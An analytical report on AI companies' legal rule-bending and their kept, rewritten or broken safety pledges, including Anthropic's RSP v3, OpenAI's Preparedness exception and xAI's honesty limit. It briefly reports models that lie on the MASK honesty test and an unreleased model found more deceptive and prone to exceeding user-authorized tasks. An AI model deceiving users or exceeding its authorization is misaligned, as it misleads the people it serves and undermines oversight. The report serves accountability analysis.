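The other episode concerns an internal procedure. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint safety board to review powerful models before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's approval (Roose, 2024, *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance*, New York Times). Microsoft first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model, but later confirmed that a small test had used an early version of GPT-4 and that the board hadn't reviewed it beforehand.

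Microsoft therefore admitted the main facts. The breach was mostly Microsoft's, and OpenAI's part was how its leaders reacted. Hagey (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman’s Firing From OpenAI* that an OpenAI director learned about the test from an employee in a hallway, after a long board meeting at which Altman hadn't mentioned it. Kokotajlo said the safety board did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the product more widely.

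The skipped review of a new model is the item on these companies' records closest to the danger that safety pledges address. The lapse was small and caused no known serious harm. Vaughan's work on NASA suggests that such a review is more likely to be skipped again if nobody objects the first time, but one test is too little to show that this happened at OpenAI.

### Google and the French publishers

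The French competition authority fined Google €250 million in March 2024 for breaking commitments the company had made less than two years earlier. French law entitles news publishers to payment when online platforms reuse their articles, and the authority had ordered Google to negotiate with them in good faith. In July 2021 it fined Google €500 million for failing to do so. Google then offered commitments to close the case, and the authority made them binding in June 2022.

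The authority found that Google had broken four of the seven commitments. Google had failed to negotiate on transparent terms and within the agreed time, and it hadn't given publishers the information they needed to judge its offers. It had also used publishers' content in its chatbot Bard, later renamed Gemini, without telling them or the authority. Until September 2023, publishers had no technical way to keep their articles out of Bard without also affecting how they appeared in Google's search results. The authority did not decide whether this use of their articles infringed publishers' rights.

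Google agreed not to contest the facts, which made it eligible to settle, and proposed corrective measures. It also called the fine disproportionate and said it had settled because it was time to move on. The fine equaled about eight hours of its parent company's 2023 revenue.

This is the only case among the five companies in which a regulator found that a company had broken commitments it had itself proposed. Unlike a safety pledge, these commitments were binding. If Google neglected promises that a regulator was checking and could fine it for breaking, an unenforceable promise is even less reassuring. However, these commitments were about money, and Google had offered them under pressure. Short and Toffel found that factories were less likely to follow through on promises made under an explicit threat.

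### DeepMind and the hospital records

An older case involved both a bent rule and an assurance that was later weakened. Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in 2014. In September 2015 DeepMind agreed with the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, to develop Streams, an app that alerts doctors when a patient may have acute kidney injury. The app had a good purpose, because the condition is dangerous and doctors often catch it late.

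To test an app for detecting kidney injury, the Royal Free gave DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients. The records included details of HIV infections, drug overdoses and abortions. Hodson (2016) disclosed the agreement's scope in the New Scientist article *Revealed: Google AI has access to huge haul of NHS patient data*. The Royal Free relied on a rule that lets British hospitals share a patient's records without asking when the sharing is for that patient's own treatment. But the app was still being tested, and most of the 1.6 million patients had no kidney injury for it to detect.

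In response to the criticism, DeepMind publicly promised never to link patient data to Google accounts, products or services. It also appointed a panel of independent reviewers to examine its health work.

The UK's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, ruled in July 2017 that the Royal Free had broken data protection law. It found that patients wouldn't reasonably have expected the hospital to use their records in this way and that the hospital hadn't told them enough. It imposed no fine, but required the hospital to establish a proper legal basis for the work, assess the privacy risks and commission an audit. The ruling was against the hospital, which was legally responsible for the data, and not DeepMind. But DeepMind admitted that it had underestimated the complexity of the health service and its rules on patient data, and wrote that it "got that wrong".

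In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move into Google as part of a new division called Google Health. The independent panel ended. The transfer was complete by September 2019, after several hospitals agreed to move their contracts.

Critics called this a broken promise. DeepMind replied that hospitals still controlled the data and would decide how anyone used it. Both descriptions are defensible. Nobody has shown that Google linked patient records to its users' accounts, so the assurance may have held in the literal sense. But patients had heard that a separate company with outside reviewers stood between their records and Google, and that separation disappeared. This is closer to evading or rewriting a promise than to breaking it outright.

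A patient later sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of everyone affected. The High Court dismissed the claim in 2023 because he couldn't show that each of the 1.6 million people had a viable case, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in 2024. The dismissal did not establish that the sharing was lawful.

As the hypothesis predicts, the procedural lapse came first, in 2015, and the diluted assurance followed three years later. But as with WhatsApp, there is a simpler explanation. Google already owned DeepMind and was building a health business, so it would have had the same reason to absorb Streams even if DeepMind had handled patient data faultlessly.

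### What leaders did about it

Only the stormwater permits and the test in India would strike most people as minor, so these episodes are little evidence of whether tolerating small breaches leads to larger ones. They are better evidence of how leaders react to a legal obstacle. Executives or founders at xAI, Anthropic and Meta took part in the decision or approved it, while OpenAI's chief executive said he hadn't known. Most of the companies changed the practice after outsiders exposed it or a court intervened. The main exception is Anthropic, which started buying books before anyone sued.

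All five companies also appear in the table, so there is no leading developer with a clean record to compare them with. In the table, "proved" means a court or regulator has made a finding, and "alleged" means none has yet.

| Company | Rule | Status | Leadership response |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Air permits in Memphis, 2024–25 | Alleged; county officials accepted an exemption | Removed unpermitted turbines after a threat to sue, then used the same approach in Mississippi |
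| xAI | Air permits in Southaven, from 2025 | Alleged; judge rejected the claimed exemption in October 2026, liability undecided | Relied on the state's letter, added turbines during the lawsuit, agreed to remove all by July 2027 |
| xAI | Stormwater permits in Southaven, 2026 | State inspectors reported violations; penalty under negotiation | Told investors and said it was cooperating |
| Anthropic | Copyright in pirated books, 2021–22 | Judge rejected its fair-use defence in June 2025; settled for $1.5 billion | Co-founder did much of the downloading; company later bought printed books and agreed to destroy pirated files |
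| Meta | Copyright in pirated books | Use documented; judge ruled for Meta on training in June 2025 and left the uploading claim open | Memo records approval after the question went to "MZ"; company says its use was fair |
| OpenAI | Whistleblower rules, through exit agreements | Terms admitted and withdrawn in May 2024; illegality alleged to the SEC in July 2024 | Altman apologized and said he hadn't known |
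| OpenAI and Microsoft | Joint safety review before a GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Admitted by Microsoft in June 2024 | Altman reportedly didn't mention it at a board meeting; Microsoft first denied it |
| Google | Binding commitments to French publishers | Proved in March 2024; €250 million fine, facts not contested | Proposed corrections and called the fine disproportionate |
| Google DeepMind | Data protection law at the Royal Free, 2015–17 | Proved against the hospital in July 2017; no fine | DeepMind admitted mistakes, then moved the app to Google in 2018–19 |

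## Which safety pledges have AI companies kept, weakened or broken?

xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have each weakened or missed at least one public safety pledge. Most of the retreats were open rewritings, and the clearest breach is xAI's release of a model that failed the company's own honesty test. Anthropic and OpenAI have also held back models or turned down business on safety grounds, but mostly through new decisions rather than because an old promise required it.

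### Scores on the White House commitments

Seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, and nine more signed over the following year. Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insiders who might steal its models.

OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple scored lowest, with 13 percent. The average was 53 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, had the six highest scores.

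Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent. This commitment had three indicators, so the 16 companies together earned about 8 of 48 possible points. All of those points went to Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which together earned only about half the points available to them. Some of the other signatories develop few models, so the commitment meant little for them.

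Wang and colleagues counted only what the companies had published and deliberately excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis, although just one of the eight commitments involved reporting to the public. A company may also have good security reasons for not describing how it protects its model weights.

The scores also can't show whether a company abandoned a pledge, because they don't compare its behaviour before and after it signed. OpenAI scored highest on evidence up to the end of 2024, the year it dissolved a safety team it had promised a fifth of its computing power. xAI never signed the commitments, so it has no score.

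### Four companies retreat from pausing

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit research and campaign group, found in its July 2026 *AI Safety Index* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Some now make pausing depend on what their competitors do.

Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence available by 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+ despite its retreat. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+ and xAI got an F.

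The institute is not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long argued for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the experts share its concerns. The French company Mistral, which came last, complained that the method penalizes developers who let customers download and modify their models.

That matters more for the grades than for the finding about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new versions of a published pledge. The finding is better supported for some companies than for others. The institute asks Anthropic to reverse its "walk-back" on pausing and Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding", but its advice to OpenAI and Meta concerns other matters, such as the power of OpenAI's leaders to overrule the company's safety advisers.

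All four companies had also signed the Seoul commitments. A company doesn't withdraw from those commitments by changing its own framework, although the Seoul text allows its approach to evolve.

### How Anthropic rewrote its pause commitment

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. When Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024, it said it was keeping its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

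Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that unconditional promise. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what the company thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risks low. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", and gives competition as the reason.

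Anthropic's own plans differ most from its advice to the industry for the most capable models. But it expects to meet the standard it recommends on its own for a model that could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known biological weapon.

If a model could do the work of a large, top-tier research team, Anthropic recommends that its developer make a strong argument that even a powerful state couldn't use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic's own plan for such a model is a list of projects, including ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work and systematic tests of the model's behaviour. Anthropic could complete all of them without meeting the standard it recommends.

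Anthropic still promises to delay such models in some circumstances. If it has clear evidence that it is ahead of every rival, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its close rivals have contained the risk, it will wait until its own protections match theirs.

Anthropic has not promised to delay if three companies are equally advanced and one of them is careless, which is also when keeping its original promise would have hurt it the most.

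The new version requires less restraint from Anthropic overall, but more disclosure and review. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead partly by arguing that rival models pose similar dangers anyway, its board and the trust that helps choose the board must approve the report. An outside reviewer must examine any report that covers a highly capable model if Anthropic has cut important information from the public version.

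Anthropic rewrote the commitment rather than breaching it, and announced the change. It said it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would pause while less careful rivals carried on. Holden Karnofsky (2026), who works at Anthropic and helped design the original policy, defends the change in a personal capacity in *responsible scaling policy v3*. He says the company had always warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones, but concedes that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself.

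That is a good answer to anyone who accuses Anthropic of deception. It also means the industry's best-known pause commitment was weaker from the start than many people believed.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and 8 July 2026, according to its list of versions and the July 2026 edition, compared with three times in the 29 months before version 3.0. Some of the recent changes may be improvements, but outsiders will struggle to hold a company to a text that changes almost every month.

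### An exception at OpenAI and a deletion at Google

OpenAI kept its danger thresholds, but a clause it added to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025 lets it get around them by adjusting its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

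These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The clause still weakens OpenAI's pledge less than Anthropic's change weakened its own, because OpenAI must apply its safeguards unless it publicly invokes the exception. Anthropic no longer has to pause in a close race unless it has strong evidence that all its close rivals have contained the risk.

Google removed a pledge altogether. In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, Google published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. In February 2025 it replaced these with principles that had no such list. Google said its work would still follow widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but international law permits many weapons that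 the old pledge ruled out.

The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also moved away from earlier bans on military uses and began seeking defence work between 2024 and 2026. A ban on weapons work is a different kind of promise from a pause commitment because it concerns whom a company serves, not whether its models are under control. Google's ban is still useful evidence because it was simple and public, and lasted almost seven years before the company dropped it.

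### Two arguments over wording

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. It was the first model the company had rated "High" for cybersecurity, meaning it might give serious help to hackers. Gallagher reads OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as requiring safeguards at that rating against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. OpenAI said in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

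OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown this ability. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the wording was clear.

OpenAI's reading has a more serious problem than grammar, because the company also said it had no robust way to test for long-range autonomy. If a safeguard applies only after a model shows an ability that nobody can reliably measure, the company can put it off almost indefinitely. Read this way, the rule offers little protection, even if OpenAI sincerely meant it that way.

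Google's dispute concerned Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. On 12 February 2026 the company released an updated version that scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its safety framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", and a score that much higher seems to qualify.

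The Midas Project, the campaign group whose tracker Gallagher uses, asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that that model's evaluations applied. Google later added that it had done further safety evaluations before the launch.

A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on 3.1 Pro, which would mean the public used an undocumented model for seven days.

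The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't prove that Google broke its promise. If Google did run the extra evaluations, it may have kept its pledge to test and failed only to publish the results on time. But its two answers don't fit together well, because it wouldn't have needed further tests if the old ones applied. An independent auditor with access to Google's records could probably have settled the question in a day.

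### Missed promises at xAI and OpenAI

As one of the Seoul signatories, xAI promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. It published a draft that month, but much of it was placeholder text. It published a fuller version in August, six months late by Gallagher's count.

xAI's August framework included an unusually clear rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will state things that contradict what it appears to believe. About a week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 percent of the time on the test.

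xAI argued that the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for writing code. That makes the case partly one of evasion, and a coding assistant does have fewer occasions to mislead people about politics or medicine. But Gallagher answers that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a model that acts on a computer by itself than in one that only chats. She files the case under ignoring the rules, which seems right, since the company had published its limit only days earlier and the model missed it by almost 22 percentage points.

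xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49 percent, just inside the limit. On a test with 1,000 questions, chance alone would typically move such a score by 1.6 points in either direction, so a result that close to the limit is weak evidence that the model meets it. The Future of Life Institute reports that xAI has no procedure linking a failed threshold to a decision about release. If so, the number in the framework was never a real limit.

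OpenAI's most specific missed promise dates from July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Ten months later, both leaders of the team resigned and OpenAI dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never gave it anything close to the promised share.

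Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly agreed with Leike that the company had "a lot more to do" and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI moved the remaining researchers to other teams. It could argue that their work there also counts towards the pledge, which runs until July 2027, but it has not published figures that would let anyone check. On the available evidence, OpenAI probably broke the pledge.

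The pledge was also less generous than it sounded, because it covered only computing power secured by mid-2023. If a company sets aside 20 of its 100 units of computing power and then doubles its total every year, those 20 units fall from 20 percent of the total to 1.25 percent after four years.

### What companies kept at a cost

Kept pledges are harder to find than broken ones because watchdogs list violations, while there may be no public record when a company holds back a model without announcing it.

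Anthropic's original policy worked roughly as designed at least once. In May 2025 the company couldn't rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had crossed the threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons, so it released the model with the stronger protections that the RSP required, including filters that block dangerous requests. However, eight days before the release, Anthropic had made its promise somewhat easier to keep by narrowing the required security standard so that it no longer covered the most sophisticated insiders.

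A more expensive case came in February 2026, the same month Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of the company's models. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic refused over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost its contract. The contract was worth up to $200 million, about 1 percent of the nearly $20 billion a year that Gallagher reports Anthropic was then earning. The Pentagon also declared the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors.

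In this refusal, Anthropic kept its existing restrictions on both uses even though a powerful customer had told it to remove them. The restrictions came from terms separate from the RSP and were narrower than Anthropic's earlier military ban.

It is also hard to enforce. Reports later linked Anthropic's technology to an American strike that killed around 120 children at an Iranian school. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said he didn't know how the military had used the system, but that this use wouldn't cross Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision. A company that can't see how a customer uses its model has to rely on the customer's assurance that it is following the limits.

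In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized.

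The decision meant that OpenAI gave up a product launch amid fierce competition, although it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Jain's explanation suggests that OpenAI applied an existing internal standard. Outsiders can't tell whether any published pledge required it to do so, so the decision is better evidence that OpenAI was cautious than that it kept a promise.

In the same week, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff's security concerns months before a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Duball summarizes the report in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* and notes that OpenAI faces a lawsuit over the breach. These events may partly explain the company's caution with GPT-6.1 Astra.

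### Anthropic's pause of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. The company may extend the delay in January if it isn't satisfied with its progress. Nolan (2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*) reports that it had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision.

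News reports described the pause differently. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) presented it as a halt to the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) described a delay to pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model. The difference matters less than it seems, because a delay to pretraining also delays every later stage, including release.

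Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival is three months behind, a six-week delay gives up nearly half the lead. Investors didn't seem to mind, since Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. But the company had been listed for less than two weeks, and one morning's trading is a poor measure of what a delay will cost.

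The pause was a new decision. The RSP requires Anthropic to delay only when it is clearly ahead or when all its close rivals have strong protections, and Amodei's description of the race makes a clear lead unlikely. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls the company's actions "voluntary and unilateral". They follow his argument two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), that developers must improve their models more slowly, but that essay didn't commit Anthropic to a particular delay.

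Anthropic therefore chose to delay in November, although it had declined in February to promise that it would. This is good evidence that its leaders are currently willing to slow down. It doesn't make the company's pledges more dependable, because Anthropic can end a voluntary delay at any time without breaking a promise.

Anthropic seems to be on track to keep one promise from September. It committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and Amodei reports that this has begun. He has also announced a trial in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a significantly more powerful new model to help develop the next one, though he wants the industry to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days. He added that Anthropic would stop altogether if it concluded that AI couldn't be built safely, but he gave no test for deciding that.

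Days before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, has a more mixed view. He responds to Amodei's claim that Anthropic often gave up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts the company, but says that at other times it doesn't. The record of 2026 supports him, since Anthropic lost a large contract by its own choice and dropped a safety pledge in the same month.

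### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement with President Trump called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. (Some reports list SpaceX, which owns xAI, as the signatory.) According to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, the agreement has four layers: controls on the models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. A board-level committee is supposed to review progress reports on the controls, according to Duball. Neither source describes a promise to pause.

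Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement has no stated penalty for companies that ignore it (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that it was a start and not the only thing the companies would ever do.

Supporters of light regulation welcomed the Joint Commitment on Frontier AI. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) calls it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but says it leaves other questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

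The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one respect, because independent auditors could monitor compliance. Wang and colleagues identified the lack of any way to do this as the main flaw in those commitments. They also recommended making promises precise and letting the public verify them. The accord is a single page shared by a chip maker and five model developers, so it is unlikely to be precise, and outsiders would learn nothing from an audit that stays confidential. Two months after the signing, it is too early to say whether the companies are keeping to the accord.

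### The record by company

The table groups the cases by outcome. "Alleged" means that the company disputes the charge and no independent body has ruled on it.

| Company | Pledge | Outcome | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Breach: full version six months late | August 2025 |
| xAI | Don't deploy a model that lies more than half the time on MASK | Breach: released one at 71.9 percent; xAI says the limit didn't cover coding models | August 2025 |
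| OpenAI | A fifth of the computing power secured by July 2023 for Superalignment | Probable breach: team dissolved, no figures published | May 2024 |
| OpenAI | Misalignment safeguards for models rated "High" | Alleged evasion with GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 |
| Google | New evaluations after a material gain in performance | Alleged evasion with Deep Think; Google says it ran extra tests | February 2026 |
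| Google | No AI for weapons | Rewritten: pledge deleted | February 2025 |
| OpenAI | Required safeguards, with no exception for rivals' conduct | Rewritten: exception added | April 2025 |
| Anthropic | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Rewritten: now depends on competitors | February 2026 |
| Google DeepMind and Meta | Pause alone near danger thresholds | Weakened or voided, according to the Future of Life Institute | By July 2026 |
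| Anthropic | Stronger protections once a model may help with weapons | Kept, after narrowing the security standard | May 2025 |
| Anthropic | Limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance | Kept, at the cost of a Pentagon contract | February 2026 |
| Anthropic | Independent evaluators inside the company | Under way, by Amodei's account | From September 2026 |
| OpenAI | No published pledge clearly required it | Held back GPT-6.1 Astra under company standards | September 2026 |
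| Anthropic | No standing pledge required it | Fresh decision: delayed its next model by at least six weeks | November 2026 |
| Six companies | White House accord on controls, monitoring, audits and board oversight | Too early to judge; no penalties | Signed September 2026 |

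## Does past rule-bending explain which AI safety pledges were dropped?

Past rule-bending explains little about which pledges the companies dropped, except perhaps at xAI. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have very different legal records, yet all four weakened promises to pause work on dangerous models. Competition explains this better. Rule-bending could still predict dropped pledges, because five companies are too few to test the idea properly.

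### Which came first

At all five companies, some rule-bending came before a retreat from a safety pledge. This is weaker support for the hypothesis than it seems, because the companies made most of these pledges in 2023 or later, and almost any rule-bending in earlier years was bound to come before any retreat from them.

A forecaster also had to know about the rule-bending before the pledge failed. The table therefore gives the date by which outsiders knew.

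| Company | Rule-bending | Public by | Retreat from a pledge | Warning available in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Turbines without air permits, from June 2024 | April 2025 | Framework late from February 2025; honesty limit broken in August 2025 | Only for the honesty limit |
| Anthropic | Pirated books, 2021–22 | June 2025 | Pause promise rewritten, February 2026 | Yes |
| Meta | Breaches of its 2012 privacy order | July 2019 | Pause promise weakened by July 2026 | Yes |
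| OpenAI | Skipped safety review in India, 2022; exit agreements | May–June 2024 | Computing pledge probably broken by May 2024; exception for rivals' conduct added in April 2025 | Only for the exception |
| Google | Failure to negotiate in good faith with French publishers | July 2021 | Weapons ban deleted, February 2025; pause promise weakened by July 2026 | Yes |

OpenAI shows why it matters when rule-bending became known. When the company promised its Superalignment team a fifth of its computing power in July 2023, outsiders did not know about the exit agreements or the test in India. They learned of both around the time the team dissolved or just afterwards.

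Some of xAI's legal trouble also came too late to serve as a warning. In January 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, demanded that the company stop the creation and distribution of sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026). By then xAI had broken its honesty limit. The letter could still serve as a warning about xAI's newer promises, such as the White House accord it signed in September 2026. If the hypothesis is right, xAI should be among the first signatories to neglect that accord.

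In four of the companies, the same person was in charge throughout. Elon Musk runs xAI, Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta and Sam Altman runs OpenAI. Dario Amodei was in charge of Anthropic when it downloaded pirated books. He and the board later unanimously approved the weaker pause policy, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarizes a TIME article. Google's case is less clear, because the people who negotiated with French publishers probably didn't set its AI policy.

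This continuity fits the idea that a leader has the same attitude to all rules. But nearly all the companies show this continuity, so it can't explain why some kept more of their pledges than others.

### xAI fits and OpenAI doesn't

xAI has a poor record on both counts. It ran turbines without permits, then broke its own limit on dishonest models about a week after publishing it. The Future of Life Institute gave it an F in July 2026, and Axios reports that it had fallen from fourth place to seventh since the previous edition of the index.

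The grade may exaggerate the problem, however. The institute supplemented public evidence with a survey, and four of the nine companies didn't answer it, including all three that received failing grades. A company that doesn't answer may have something to hide, but it also gives the graders less evidence that could raise its grade.

Past rule-bending doesn't explain OpenAI's behavior well. OpenAI scored highest of 16 companies on the White House commitments, yet it probably broke one of the most specific promises any of them had made. Its known rule-bending before then was fairly minor, and Microsoft was mainly responsible for the skipped review in India.

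Anthropic fits the hypothesis just as poorly. It paid $1.5 billion over pirated books, yet it received the institute's highest grade and gave up a Pentagon contract to keep its limits on military use. If carelessness about the law carried over to safety, it should have ranked near the bottom.

The hypothesis still fails when applied only to outright breaches. xAI fits, but Google, which broke binding commitments to the French authorities, removed its weapons ban publicly. OpenAI, meanwhile, probably broke its computing pledge without ever withdrawing it.

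### Why five companies can't settle it

Suppose someone ranks the five companies from worst to best on rule-bending, then again on safety pledges. Five companies can be ranked in 120 ways (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). If the two records were unrelated, the rankings would match perfectly by chance 1 time in 120, or about 0.8 percent of the time.

Four other rankings are one swap of neighbours away from a perfect match, so the chance of a match at least that good arising by luck is 5 in 120, or about 4 percent. Another nine rankings are two swaps away, and including them raises the chance to 14 in 120, or about 12 percent. Researchers often want a figure below 5 percent before they take a pattern seriously, so the rankings could differ by at most one swap to meet that threshold.

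The real records don't match that well. The institute's grades are only a rough stand-in for the pledge ranking because they cover safety in general. From worst to best, the order is xAI, Meta, Google and OpenAI (tied), then Anthropic. A critic who ranked rule-bending by how far leaders took part in it might order the companies, again from the worst, as xAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Matching that order to the grades takes two swaps of neighbouring companies, even if the tie is broken in the hypothesis's favour.

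A ranking of rule-bending based only on official findings might put Meta and Google first, because regulators have ruled against both, followed by Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI. That order is four swaps of adjacent companies away from the ranking by dropped pledges, and a random order would match at least as well 41 percent of the time (49 in 120). Both rankings of rule-bending are defensible, so the result depends heavily on who does the ranking.

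Even these percentages make the hypothesis look stronger than it is. They are valid only if the companies differ clearly in how they treated their pledges, but four of the five weakened the same kind of promise. If those four count as tied, the compliance records can only predict which company differs from the other four, and a random guess would be right 1 time in 5.

A company that made few or weak safety pledges has less to abandon. Anthropic's framework included an unusually strong promise to pause, which the company later dropped. xAI had signed the Seoul commitments, but its own framework had no procedure linking a failed threshold to a release decision, so it had less to withdraw. The number of pledges made also affects the comparison. If one company drops three of ten promises and another drops one of two, the first has dropped more promises but the second has dropped a larger share.

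The four retreats may provide little more evidence than one would, because the companies did not decide independently. OpenAI's exception and Anthropic's new rules on delay both depend on what rivals do, so one company's retreat can lead to another's.

### The rival explanations

Each of the four main alternatives makes a different prediction about which pledges should fail.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What fits | What doesn't |
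|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Companies retreat together, mostly from their costliest pledges | Four companies weakened promises to pause | Anthropic delayed its next model on its own in November 2026 |
| No enforcement | Pledges that nobody checks or punishes go first | OpenAI's computing pledge, for which it published no figures | xAI broke a limit that anyone could check |
| Bad design or new evidence | Companies drop what proved unworkable and keep what worked | Anthropic kept its safeguards against weapons misuse | Google dropped a weapons ban that had lasted almost seven years |
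| Replacement by law | Pledges disappear once a law covers the same ground | Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with California's law | That law doesn't require a pause |

These explanations can overlap. A company might drop a badly designed pledge because a competitor is catching up and no regulator will object.

### Competition

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the plainest version of this explanation. He told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models, and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Futurism reports. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the new policy as arguing similarly that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind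 had suggested that without regulation, no company could slow down alone, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted this outcome in July 2024, 19 months before Anthropic changed its policy. Gallagher quotes their warning that policies like Anthropic's "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They argued that training a leading model can cost billions of dollars, and that the investors and computing suppliers who make that possible won't tolerate promises that reduce their returns. In their view, even a company that starts out caring about safety must therefore act like a profit-maximizer to stay at the frontier.

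They deserve credit for saying so in advance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI companies, wrote after Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy that he had been right to call the policy empty. A reader of Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) asked where Yudkowsky had said so beforehand.

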